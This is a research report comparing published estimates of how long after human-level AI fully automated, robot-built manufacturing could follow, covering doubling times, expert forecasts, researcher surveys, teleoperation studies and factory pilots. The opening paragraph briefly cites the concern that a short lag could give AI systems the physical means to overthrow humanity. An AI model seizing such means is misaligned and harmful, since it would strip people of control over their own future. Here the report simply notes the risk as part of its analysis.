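# The lag between human-level AI and fully automated manufacturing: published estimates and their assumptions

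## What is being timed: from human-level AI to factories without workers

Fully automated manufacturing is production that needs no human labour, physical or cognitive, even to make the robots and the factories. Nobody has it today. Many researchers who study the future of AI expect it to follow human-level AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Published estimates of the lag between the two run from about a year to several decades. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on robots that build robots, a short lag could let the country that leads in AI and robotics quickly gain a decisive military advantage, and could give AI systems the physical means to overthrow humanity sooner.

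The main reason to expect any lag is that software can be copied, while machines have to be built. A developer who has trained a capable AI system can run millions of copies at once, whereas Forethought thinks it would take years to build millions of even a perfect humanoid robot. Physical work is also harder to automate, because it is more varied and leaves fewer records for AI to learn from. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives rough times for the computer industry: about three months to train a leading AI model, many months to produce a stock of chips to a new design, and years to build a new chip plant.

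### Start points and end points

One way to measure the lag is to start from AI that can do any job a person can do remotely at a computer. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from a similar point, AI that does the cognitive work humans do. But OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Cotra quoted in January 2026 when she called for clearer milestones. This definition doesn't exclude physical work. If "most" work includes a good deal of manual work, capable robots have to exist before AGI does, and much of the lag is over before the measurement starts.

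Other estimates start from superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than any person could. A lag measured from this point should be shorter, since the AI engineers working on robots are already superhuman and may have been working on them for some time. A third option is to start from a robot that already works. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robotics, allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

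Human-level AI may not have a sharp date either. Davidson and colleagues define the transition from human-driven to AI-driven AI research by comparing the effect of adding 1% more AI labour with that of adding 1% more human labour. The transition begins when the AI effect exceeds a tenth of the human effect, and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. They call these cut-offs arbitrary, and think the transition could take anywhere from months to decades.

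The end points differ even more. The earliest is the first factory without workers, which could come soon but change little, because it could still buy parts from many factories that employ people. Another is a level of production, such as a billion robots a year, or roughly one for every eight people. Binder's is a fully automated economy that doubles its output about once a year.

The most demanding end point is self-sufficient AI, a term used by Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In Cotra and Lee's published conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes AI systems with their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots, which could maintain themselves and keep growing if a plague killed every human. They would have to run the power stations, dig up quartz and turn it into chips. Cotra calls this a late milestone and suggests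 weaker ones, defined by how many people the AI systems would still need and how skilled those people would have to be. She guesses that today's systems would need tens of millions of people.

Lee's doubts explain why going from "hardly any workers" to "no workers" could take a long time. He expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person hired for the rest. That remaining work is scattered across the world, so if a mine in Chile needs someone for the last 1%, that person has to be in Chile. He also recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

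A hypothetical timeline shows how much the choice of start and end points matters. Suppose AI can do all remote work in year 0 and becomes superintelligent in year 1. A robot first does a factory worker's job reliably in year 4, and the first factory without workers opens in year 6. Robot production reaches a billion a year in year 12. In year 13, the world's physical output doubles within a single year for the first time, and in year 15 AI becomes self-sufficient.

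| Clock starts with | First factory without workers | A billion robots a year | Physical output doubles in a year | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does all remote work | 6 years | 12 years | 13 years | 15 years |
| Superintelligence | 5 years | 11 years | 12 years | 14 years |
| Robots that already work | 2 years | 8 years | 9 years | 11 years |

Two forecasters who agreed on every date in this history could publish lags of two years and fifteen.

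### Steps that overlap

Between the start and the end lie several kinds of work. With dates from the same invented history, they are:

- adequate robot bodies, with hands, strength and durability good enough for factory work (years 0 to 4);
- adequate control, meaning AI that can use those bodies as well as a worker uses their own (years 0 to 3);
- first plants, whether new or refitted (years 3 to 6);
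- scale-up of parts and factories (years 4 to 12);
- robots building robots, along with the parts, factories and mines behind them (years 6 to 15).

These durations add up to 27 years, but only 15 calendar years pass because much of the work overlaps. The sum is therefore an upper limit on the lag, reached only if each step waits for the one before it to finish. The lag must also be at least as long as the longest step, here nine years, unless that step was already under way when the clock started. The upper limit assumes that some step is always in progress, so a two-year wait for a permit during which nothing else happens has to be counted as a step.

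Sources disagree about how much overlap to expect. Forethought expects physical work to pass from people to machines gradually, with existing factories switching to robot production while new ones go up. Davidson and colleagues expect something similar for AI and chips, with software still improving after automated chip production has begun. Lee's objection concerns durability. If a robot's elbow motor grinds down after a week, no company can make money from the robot, however many it could build. This objection applies more to robots' bodies than to their control software. A maker can load better software onto robots it has already sold, so production can start before the software is finished. Worn-out elbows are much harder to fix remotely, and a company that scales up too early may have to scrap both the robots and the tooling.

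### Doubling time and the learning curve

Many estimates rest on doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, because it strongly affects how long a large increase in production takes. An industry that makes 16,000 robots a year and has to reach a billion a year must grow 62,500-fold, which takes about sixteen doublings (2^16 = 65,536). Sixteen doublings take 8 years at six months each, 16 years at one year each, and 32 years at two years each.

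The starting number matters far less. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* counts 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, and starting from that number adds just one doubling.

A doubling time can describe either yearly output or the stock, the number of machines in existence. According to Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, factories worldwide installed 254,000 industrial robots (mostly arms on fixed mounts) in 2015 and 603,000 in 2025, a doubling in about eight years. The stock reached 5 million in 2025, which the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts at more than double the number seven years earlier. Under steady exponential growth, output and stock have the same doubling time. But if carmakers switched their plants to making robots, yearly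 output could jump several times over while the stock took longer to catch up. For robots that build robots, the stock matters more, because the existing machines do the work.

Doubling times can change, and the usual reason to expect them to shrink is the learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The cost of the *n*th unit equals the cost of the first times *n* to the power of −*b*, where a larger *b* means cost falls faster, so cost halves every 1/*b* doublings. If that takes three doublings, the cost of a $100,000 robot falls to about $79,000 after the first, $63,000 after the second and $50,000 after the third. A young product gets through its early doublings quickly because they require few units. If 100,000 humanoids have ever been made, three doublings take only 700,000 more.

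Forethought gathered published figures for how many doublings it takes to halve the cost: 1 to 10 for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy technologies and 3 for the economy as a whole. Computer chips, which Forethought treats as an outlier, needed only a fifth of a doubling. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same robots and factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Forethought expects this to happen once for every one to five doublings of the robot stock.

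If the first of the sixteen doublings above takes a year, all sixteen take 16 years without learning. They take about 9 years if the pace doubles after every fifth doubling, about 6 if it doubles after every third, and about 2 if it doubles after each one.

Much therefore depends on a number that nobody knows well. Forethought says it has no trustworthy data for robots; the one robot figure in its table comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish the raw data. Forethought also concedes that if factories, machines or infrastructure have lower learning rates than robots, they could hold back everything else. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production is under way, but thinks it is hard to predict when a robot will be durable enough to mass-produce.

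### How automated factories are now

The doublings would start from an industry that is already partly, but very unevenly, automated. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has 1,066, the United States 323 and China 193.

The most automated plants are dark factories, also called lights-out factories, which can run without lighting because nobody works on the floor. Whole plants like this are rare. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* describes single lights-out cells as more common than complete factories, and the consultancy EY notes that lights-out production of electronics, car bodies or batteries is often limited to particular lines or night shifts.

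The best-known example is Xiaomi's plant in Changping, Beijing, which makes 10 million phones a year. *No lights, no workers* (VnExpress) reports founder Lei Jun's claim that 100% of the "key processes" are automated. Xiaomi's own figure for the whole line is 81%, according to *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* (SlashGear), and people still supervise and maintain the machines. The SlashGear article also corrects the advertised rate of one phone per second to one every 3.15 seconds over a full year. Someone who accepted the 100% figure could conclude that the first factory without workers opened in 2024.

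The work left to people is clearer at an older plant, the Philips shaver factory at Drachten in the Netherlands, which has 128 robot arms and nine people. La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados* lists their tasks: spot checks on finished shavers, repair and calibration when an arm fails, and reprogramming the line for each new model. In Japan, the robot maker Fanuc has robots assemble robots for up to 30 days without anyone present, but this is robots building robots only in a narrow sense, since the steel and chips still come from elsewhere.

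In other plants the workers have moved to a control room. 武 and 洪 (2026), in *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting a dark factory") for Xinhua, China's state news agency, described an ore-processing plant that staff run from a control centre two kilometres away. They also visited a machine-tool maker in Shenyang where one worker used to mind one or two machines and load them by hand. Carts and robot arms now do the loading, and a manager said efficiency had risen by 50%. They cite an official count of more than 56,000 smart factories in China at the basic level and 15 at the top level.

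Robots already weld and paint in car plants, but carmakers have yet to automate fitting the wiring harness (the bundle of cables that runs through the car) and installing the interior, according to Vezess' *Elveszik az autógyártók munkáját* (2026), a Hungarian report on research by Gartner and Warburg Research. Automating these steps would mean redesigning the car and its production, but the researchers expect a first car plant with no people on the assembly line by 2030. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that carmakers are testing humanoid robots in single or double digits per plant, and that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to train AI.

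## The published estimates and what each one counts

Only some of the published figures are lags. Others are growth rates for the number of robots once machines do the physical work, and a few are forecasts of a calendar date with no starting event to measure from. The units also differ. One author counts humanoid robots made per year, another every machine that can do physical work, and another electricity.

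### Years until a billion robots a year

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a January 2025 post, Benjamin Todd estimated that the world could be making about a billion robots a year "perhaps in under five years". He counts from when robots can do many of the physical jobs that people do. He thinks today's robots barely have the dexterity of a toddler, so any time between human-level AI and robots that capable would add to the five years.

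The five-year estimate also depends on car makers converting their plants to make robots, and Todd expects a much longer wait if they don't. Tesla at least doubled its car production in many years, but even at that pace it would take 17 years to get from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. Todd gives 30% a year as a lower bound on growth for an industry that has to build new factories, since many large companies have sustained that rate for long periods. At 30%, the same increase would take about 44 years. He guesses that superintelligence could make the process 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, which would cut the 17 years to between 2 and 9.

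Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied to that post in a comment the same month. He estimated that production would rise from 10,000 to a billion robots a year within about one year of superintelligence, the shortest lag anyone has proposed for that output. He assumed that superintelligent AI would direct every step and that the government would waive red tape. He thought the same rise would take about five years without superintelligence if governments treated humanoid robots as the key to winning a world war.

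In his fast case, Kokotajlo imagined that the AI would take a week to plan how to refit existing factories, and that people and machines would take another six months to carry out the plan, raising production a hundredfold to a million robots a year. Getting to a billion by the end of the year would take a further thousandfold rise in the second half, and he didn't describe how that would happen. He acknowledged that the guess was loose, saying he would hand-wave the remaining uncertainties and hope they cancelled out.

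*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a similar pace. Superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and by the middle of 2028 robot production is approaching a million a month. That rate, about 12 million a year, is more than six doublings short of a billion a year.

In a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the independent researcher Carl Shulman proposed converting the car industry to make robots. He reckoned that the industry at its current size could make a billion human-sized robots a year. An industry ten times as large, equal to about a third of today's economy, could make 10 billion. People would do much of the physical work at first, with AI directing them. "In less than a year", he said, the robots would produce more than all human arms and feet, and after that their number could double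 every few months.

This lag is under a year, but it starts later than human-level AI. Shulman told Patel that he was skipping ahead to a point where AI has used up most of the possible software improvements and is "wildly super intelligent". A lag measured from human-level AI would also include the months before that point.

Shulman also didn't make clear whether his year includes the time needed to convert the plants, and the arithmetic suggests that it doesn't. A robot working 168 hours a week puts in about as many hours as four people on 40-hour weeks, so a billion robots would match the hours of about four billion workers. An industry already making a billion robots a year would reach that total in roughly a year, or sooner if it also built extra factories, as Shulman expected. It would take longer if it first had to refit its plants. He noted that American industry took several years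 to convert in World War II, though without superhuman managers.

### Growth rates without a date

In 2024 Shulman gave a second long interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. His figures there were mostly rates. He thought a robot could earn back its cost in well under a year and that the energy supply could double about once a month. Both figures apply only after large improvements in technology. The monthly doubling needs solar panels roughly ten times better than today's, and Shulman did not say how long that improvement would take. The figures therefore describe an industry that is already far along, and calculating a lag from them requires a guess about how long it takes to reach that stage.

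Forethought's estimate, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is also a rate. In the main text they put the first doubling of the world's robots at "on the order of a year", given today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour. At the end of their appendix they settle on "a few years, rather than months or decades". They count from the point when AI can use robots as well as people use their own bodies and machines have taken over all physical labour. They don't say how long the period before that, in which AI directs human workers, would last.

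Whether the first doubling takes one year or a few years matters because it sets the pace for every later doubling. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the sixteen doublings needed to reach a billion robots a year take about 6 years when the first takes one year and about 18 when it takes three. Both totals could be shorter because Forethought counts all robots and other machines that do physical work, so the starting stock is larger than the number of humanoids. Existing plants could also switch to making robots first, which could shorten them further.

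Binder, writing in August 2026, measures the lag from an earlier point, when AI can do cognitive work. He supposes that AGI arrives at the time of writing, when the economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. In his scenario, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production goes from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, so he adds no time for AI to learn physical skills. Readers who reject that argument would need to add that time to his estimates.

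Binder also calculates that the fastest pace a fully automated economy could sustain with 2017 production methods is a doubling of all physical output roughly every year. The economy approaches this pace only later, and he gives no date for that. If the third doubling of electricity took one year, continuing the drop from four years to two, the economy would reach that pace six or seven years after AGI.

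Binder's figures also allow a rough comparison with Todd. If "tens of millions" means 50 million robots a year and "a few years" means four, a billion a year is a little over four doublings away. If production then doubled every year, it would reach a billion about eight years after AGI. Binder assumes no superintelligence or new technology, so he thinks his growth rate is probably too low.

He sets aside one delay too quickly. Firms take time to adopt a new technology, but he calls a few years of this delay a rounding error because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when estimating the date of the boom, but a few years could be half the lag between AGI and the boom.

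### Forecasts of a calendar date

Cotra and Lee were asked when AI would become self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. Cotra said this would more likely than not happen within 10 years, by about 2036. Lee's median was 50 years. Neither answer includes a date for human-level AI, so neither is an estimate of the lag, but both put limits on it.

Self-sufficient AI must be able to do all cognitive and physical work, so anyone who gives it better than even odds by 2036 must give human-level AI at least the same odds by then. Cotra's forecast would leave at most about six years for everything else if human-level AI arrived in 2030, and about two if it arrived in 2034. Her forecast allows so little time for the physical work because she expects companies to automate it in parallel with software and finish much of it before human-level AI arrives.

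Cotra's forecast also includes a route that may not involve factories full of robots. She thinks superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory work until it had tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely. Someone who shared her doubts about current robots but thought this route less likely would forecast a later date, and she doesn't say how much later.

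Lee puts less than 10% on self-sufficient AI within 20 years and 10% to 20% on its never happening, which leaves 30% to 40% for dates more than 50 years away. Because he gives some chance to "never", his estimate can have a median but not a meaningful average. Converting his 50-year median into a lag also requires his date for human-level AI. Cotra recalled a tweet in which he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years. Counting from then, his lag is about 40 years.

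This subtraction is rough, because the median of a gap doesn't have to equal the gap between two medians, and "wouldn't be surprised" is a weaker claim than a median. Still, it shows that mass production is the smaller part of Lee's lag. He allows 10 to 20 years for scaling up from a working prototype, which leaves another 20 to 30 for making a prototype as good as a human body and automating the last tasks.

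Lee and Cotra also disagree about know-how. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, even with the machines and textbooks intact. An AI system that had to run those plants alone could face the same problem. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, and expects later systems to work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

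### The estimates side by side

The table gives each estimate with its author's assumptions. For *AI 2027* the dates are those of the scenario.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length | AI design work | Robot ability | Capital | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, in Patel, June 2023 | Superintelligence, probably with plants already converted | Robots outproduce human arms and feet | Under 1 year, then doublings in months | Superhuman designers and managers throughout | Existing hardware under excellent control, with people filling the gaps | Car industry converts | Not part of the figure |
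| Shulman, in 80,000 Hours, 2024 | After large technical gains | No end point (a rate) | Robot pays for itself in well under 1 year; energy doubles in about 1 month | Much faster innovation | Much better than now | Most effort goes into expansion | Some countries allow rapid building |
| Todd, January 2025 | Robots that can do many physical jobs | A billion robots a year | Under 5 years with car plants, about 17 without | None in these figures; could speed things up 2 to 10 times | Good enough at the start | High profits draw in car makers | A backlash could cut demand |
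| Kokotajlo, January 2025 | Superintelligence | A billion humanoids a year | About 1 year | Superintelligence plans and directs every step | Better than today's humanoids | Owners refit existing factories | Government waives red tape |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence (end of 2027) | A million robots a month (mid-2028) | About half a year | Superintelligence designs the robots | General-purpose robots from the first | AI company buys car plants | Special zones with fewer rules |
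| Forethought, May 2025 | Machines do all physical labour | First doubling of the robot stock | About 1 year, or "a few years" | Abundant AI labour, today's physical technology | Equal to human workers | Existing plant switches first, then new factories | Not part of the figure |
| Binder, August 2026 | AGI | Electricity output doubles | About 4 years, then 2 more | Human-level AI, no new technology | AGI can run robots at once | Investors outbid other buyers | Slows the boom without stopping it |
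| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee, 2026 | None (a date) | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Large gains in general intelligence | Control is a bigger gap than bodies | Demand for chips pays for automation | Not discussed |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee, 2026 | None (a date) | Self-sufficient AI | Median 50 years | AI may lack unwritten know-how | Hands and durability fall far short | Slow and expensive, with thin margins | Approval takes time |
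| Lee, in Cotra and Lee, 2026 | Working humanoid prototype | 100 million to a billion robots in use | 10 to 20 years | Not part of the figure | Equal to a human body at the start | Cost falls predictably with volume | Not part of the figure |

Kokotajlo's lag is much shorter than Todd's, even though Kokotajlo starts counting before anyone has a capable robot and Todd starts after. Almost all of the difference comes from how much Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence could speed up factory work. Lee starts from a working robot, as Todd does, but his end point is easier to reach. It is between 100 million and a billion robots in existence, whereas Todd's is a billion new robots every year. An industry of the size Todd describes would reach Lee's lower figure in about five weeks and his upper figure in a year, yet Lee allows two to four times as long as Todd.

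The estimates also count different machines as robots. Todd and Kokotajlo mean humanoids, and Todd bases his figure on a machine of about 80 kg. Binder counts robot arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and arms on moving bases of all sizes. By his count, an economy could be well on its way to full automation and still make few humanoids. Lee, however, would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential.

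Most of the shorter estimates also come from people who have worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and told Patel that Cotra was a colleague there. He also said that Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI progress could speed up grew out of his own earlier work. Binder works for the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, and Forethought thanks him for suggesting one of its two methods. They may all be right, but they all treat an economy as a set of machines that can copy itself, with labour as the main constraint. Lee came to the question after watching self-driving cars and delivery robots spread more slowly than he expected.

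### What surveys of researchers add

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run the largest survey of researchers. It collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

AI Impacts asks researchers about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. In the latest round, researchers gave the first milestone an even chance of arriving by 2042 and the second by 2098, a gap of 56 years, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In the 2023 round, the dates were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years, according to ViveUSA's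 *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*. The 2023 respondents also gave full automation of labor a 10% chance by 2037.

The definitions don't support reading this as evidence for Lee's side, with machines matching people around 2042 and factories without workers following two generations later. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. As worded, the second milestone should come no later than the first. Both questions are also about what machines could do, not how long it would take to build enough of them, so a respondent who expected factories to take a century to convert would have no reason to give different dates for the two milestones.

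AI Impacts asked some participants one question and the rest the other, so the 56-year gap is a difference between groups, and no single participant had to state it. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain why the gap is so large, although they think differences in definition and wording contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of what AI does on a computer, while "any occupation" makes them picture plumbers, surgeons and priests. If so, the gap would reflect real doubts about physical and personal work, but it still wouldn't measure a lag in years.

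The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also attributes the 2023 gap to how AI Impacts framed the questions. But it describes the first milestone as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a weaker test than the one the researchers saw. AI could pass this weaker test without being able to do the hardest jobs, so a long wait before every occupation is automated would make sense. A reader who relied on the review's wording could easily mistake the 69-year gap for a forecast of the lag.

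Some of the gap may also come from the statistical method. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analyst fits a curve to each set and then combines the curves. An even-odds date more than 90 years after the survey, such as 2116, depends partly on the shape of the curve the analyst chose. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) favours pooling the answers to the two questions, and rates the effect on the results as large. Pooling gives a single date for human-level performance, so the gap disappears.

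The answers also change quickly between survey rounds. AI Impacts reported that the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question, between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. From 2023 to 2024, the expected date for full automation moved another 18 years earlier, while the date for human-level AI moved 5 years earlier. The gap between the two shrank by 13 years in 14 months, so it is poor evidence for a lag of any particular length.

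AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and about one in ten replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues. Including more of them might bring both dates forward, but there's no clear reason to think it would close the gap between the answers to the two questions, which comes from people interpreting similar wording differently. Experience in robotics or manufacturing would matter more for estimating the lag, but the organisers didn't select for it.

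Two long-running questions about general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus come closer to separating cognitive from physical ability. To count as "weakly general" for the first question, a single system has to pass a conversation test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learn to play an old video game. For the second, it also has to control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed scale model of a car from written instructions. Forecasters have usually dated the second milestone several years after the first.

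Those years reflect more than robotics, because the second question also requires a longer and more hostile conversation test, more knowledge and better programming. A forecaster could expect the robot part to be easy and still give a later date. The robot task is also modest. A system that assembles one model car has shown dexterity, but not that its hands would last a year on an assembly line. Such a system would be close to the working prototype from which Lee counts his 10 to 20 years.

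## Whether today's robot bodies could do factory work

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's humanoids are mostly useless because of their control software or because of their bodies. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, can test the body separately. The person supplies the intelligence, so if someone can do a job through the robot, its body is good enough for that job. A failure is weaker evidence, because operators see the work through cameras and usually can't feel what the robot touches, so even a robot with a good body can perform badly.

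### Work done by remote control

People have done skilled work by remote control for decades. Binder notes that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that operators have since used remote machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Remote control was worth the cost only where a person couldn't be there, so these cases are weak evidence of whether robots could work quickly or cheaply.

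*Mobile ALOHA* (Fu, Zhao and Finn, 2024) described a much cheaper machine, built at Stanford for $32,000, including the battery and computer. It has two arms with simple grippers on a wheeled base. The operator stands behind it, tied to it at the waist, and moves a second pair of arms whose movements the robot copies. Operators used it to cook a three-course meal, clean a public bathroom and do laundry. It can also crack eggs, mince garlic and zip up a jacket. But each arm can lift only 750 grams and is accurate only to within 5 to 8 millimetres, which would rule out a lot of factory work. These limits come from the cheap arms. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century.

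The main weakness of teleoperated robots is speed. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared bare hands with two robot arms on ten household tasks, such as folding a towel and scooping rice, repeating each task 40 times with each method. With bare hands, the average times for the ten tasks added up to 137 seconds, and 397 of 400 attempts succeeded. The best of the three existing control systems they tried took 990 seconds and succeeded 360 times. A virtual-reality system took 1,465 seconds and succeeded 309 times.

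Zhou and colleagues then added software trained on 500 recorded attempts. When it detected that an operator was heading for a mistake, it pushed gently on the controls in a safer direction. Success rose to 394 of 400, almost the same as with bare hands, and the time fell to 844 seconds. The robot's arms and hands hadn't changed, so most of the earlier failures can't have been due to the body. But the work still took six times as long as by hand.

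Some of the slowness comes from lack of practice. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) compared people moving eye-surgery instruments by hand and by remote control. By the fourth attempt, the median time was 111 seconds by remote control and 37 seconds by hand, but the gap was shrinking by about 27 seconds per attempt. The remote instrument travelled a shorter path. Fu and colleagues found that new users cut their time for one task from 75 to 36 seconds over five tries. Neither experiment shows how much of the gap would remain after months of practice, or with an AI controller that reacts faster than a person.

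If robots stayed six times slower than people, each one running around the clock would do only about two-thirds of a full-time job, instead of the work of four people at human speed. Making up the difference would take six times as many robots. That is more than two and a half extra doublings of the robot stock, or about two and a half years if the stock doubles every year.

### Hands and touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who founded Rethink Robotics, mainly criticises attempts to teach robots by showing them videos of people, but he also criticises the hardware. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and he thinks no laboratory has built anything close to what robots will need. He adds that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Most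 robot hands are still either parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s, or suction cups. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, though he has also built and sold humanoids.

Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly but lights the match in about four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need a far better sense of touch for such work. The numbness slowed her about as much as remote control slowed Zhou's operators on their easiest tasks. However, she could still feel the rest of her hand, which most robots can't.

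A reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds down an office job. Brooks replied that her dexterity was far below what manual jobs require, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag without looking and pull out the right object. His point is fair for work that a camera can't see, such as fastening a clip behind a panel, though a camera in the robot's hand could solve part of the problem.

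Robots can already do some useful work without touch. In *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), operators controlling a robot hand without touch feedback picked up a drill and pressed its trigger in 14 seconds on average, although they sometimes needed a little time to get used to the trigger. The five-fingered hand in Zhou's experiments has 16 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), compared with more than 20 for a human hand. Novices did less well in *DexTeleop-0* (2026), completing a two-handed task with a tube in 18 of 25 attempts.

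Binder thinks robots can manage without human-like hands. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, and he considers today's robot hands better than those. The comparison slightly favors his case, because many of these people still have one natural hand. His stronger argument is that factories need dexterity because engineers designed the work for people. For example, a robot with a drill mounted on its arm doesn't have to grip the drill or pull a trigger.

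Brooks himself gives an example of this kind of redesign, noting that parcel warehouses have switched to soft packaging partly because suction cups can grab it easily. He also expects that within 15 years "humanoid" will cover machines with wheels, one to three arms and, in many cases, simple grippers. So he and Binder may not be far apart on what a factory robot will look like. But Brooks rejects the promise that humanoids will take over existing jobs without any change to the workplace. Even Lee told Cotra that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. If they are right, poor hands don't prevent automation, but redesigning the workstations adds to the lag.

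### What the factory pilots measured

Pilot projects test the robot's body and software together under factory conditions. The longest recent one with published numbers was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, the Figure 02 humanoid did nothing but load sheet-metal parts there for eleven months. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Kuavo humanoids at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics* covers a wheeled robot that moves containers.

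The fastest results come from AgiBot, a Shanghai company whose robots check tablets at a plant in Nanchang. *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника*, in the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, covers one eight-hour shift by four robots. *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع*, on the Lebanese news site Lebanon24, covers a longer run in the same city, which AgiBot streamed live. In Spain, the car-parts supplier Novares taught a Unitree humanoid a task in eleven minutes, according to Innovation Post's *Novares testa l'umanoide Unitree in fabbrica*.

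| Robot and plant | Running time | Pace | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW | 1,250 hours in 11 months | Just under 72 parts an hour | Not given | Centrum.cz |
| Kuavo, ZhaoFeng | About 1,000 hours in a year | 35–40 seconds a cycle (skilled worker: 15) | Above 98% | City News Service |
| HMND 01 Alpha, Siemens | Over 8 hours | 60 containers an hour | Above 90% | Verdict |
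| AgiBot G2, Nanchang | One 8-hour shift | 310 units an hour | Above 99.9% | *24 Chasa* |
| AgiBot, Nanchang | Over 64 hours in six days | Over 60,000 tasks in all | 99.99% | Lebanon24 |
| Unitree, Novares | 1 hour | 200 cycles an hour | Not given | Innovation Post |

Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. AgiBot's would be the most important if they are accurate. A success rate of 99.99% over 60,000 tasks means about six failures in six days, and according to the Bulgarian report, the robots work as fast as people. At ZhaoFeng's 98% success rate, a robot doing about 95 cycles an hour would fail roughly twice an hour, so a person would have to stay nearby.

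The ZhaoFeng robots also seem to have run for only about 80 hours each in a year. They made 60,000 parts in 1,000 hours, or one a minute, which is plausible only if the 1,000 hours are the combined total for all the robots. The factory's early trouble with gripping was at least partly a software problem. The robots couldn't hold parts steadily until they had made about 15,000 practice grasps, with repeated adjustments to the grip force and the algorithms.

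All of these jobs involve loading, moving or checking things. City News Service reports that humanoids aren't expected to fit wiring harnesses, weld, paint or polish in car production for at least eight years. Renault already runs 11,000 conventional robots and calls human dexterity irreplaceable, but Centrum.cz reports that the company plans to go from ten humanoids at the end of 2026 to 350 a year later. Nobody has yet published evidence that a humanoid pays for itself on a production line.

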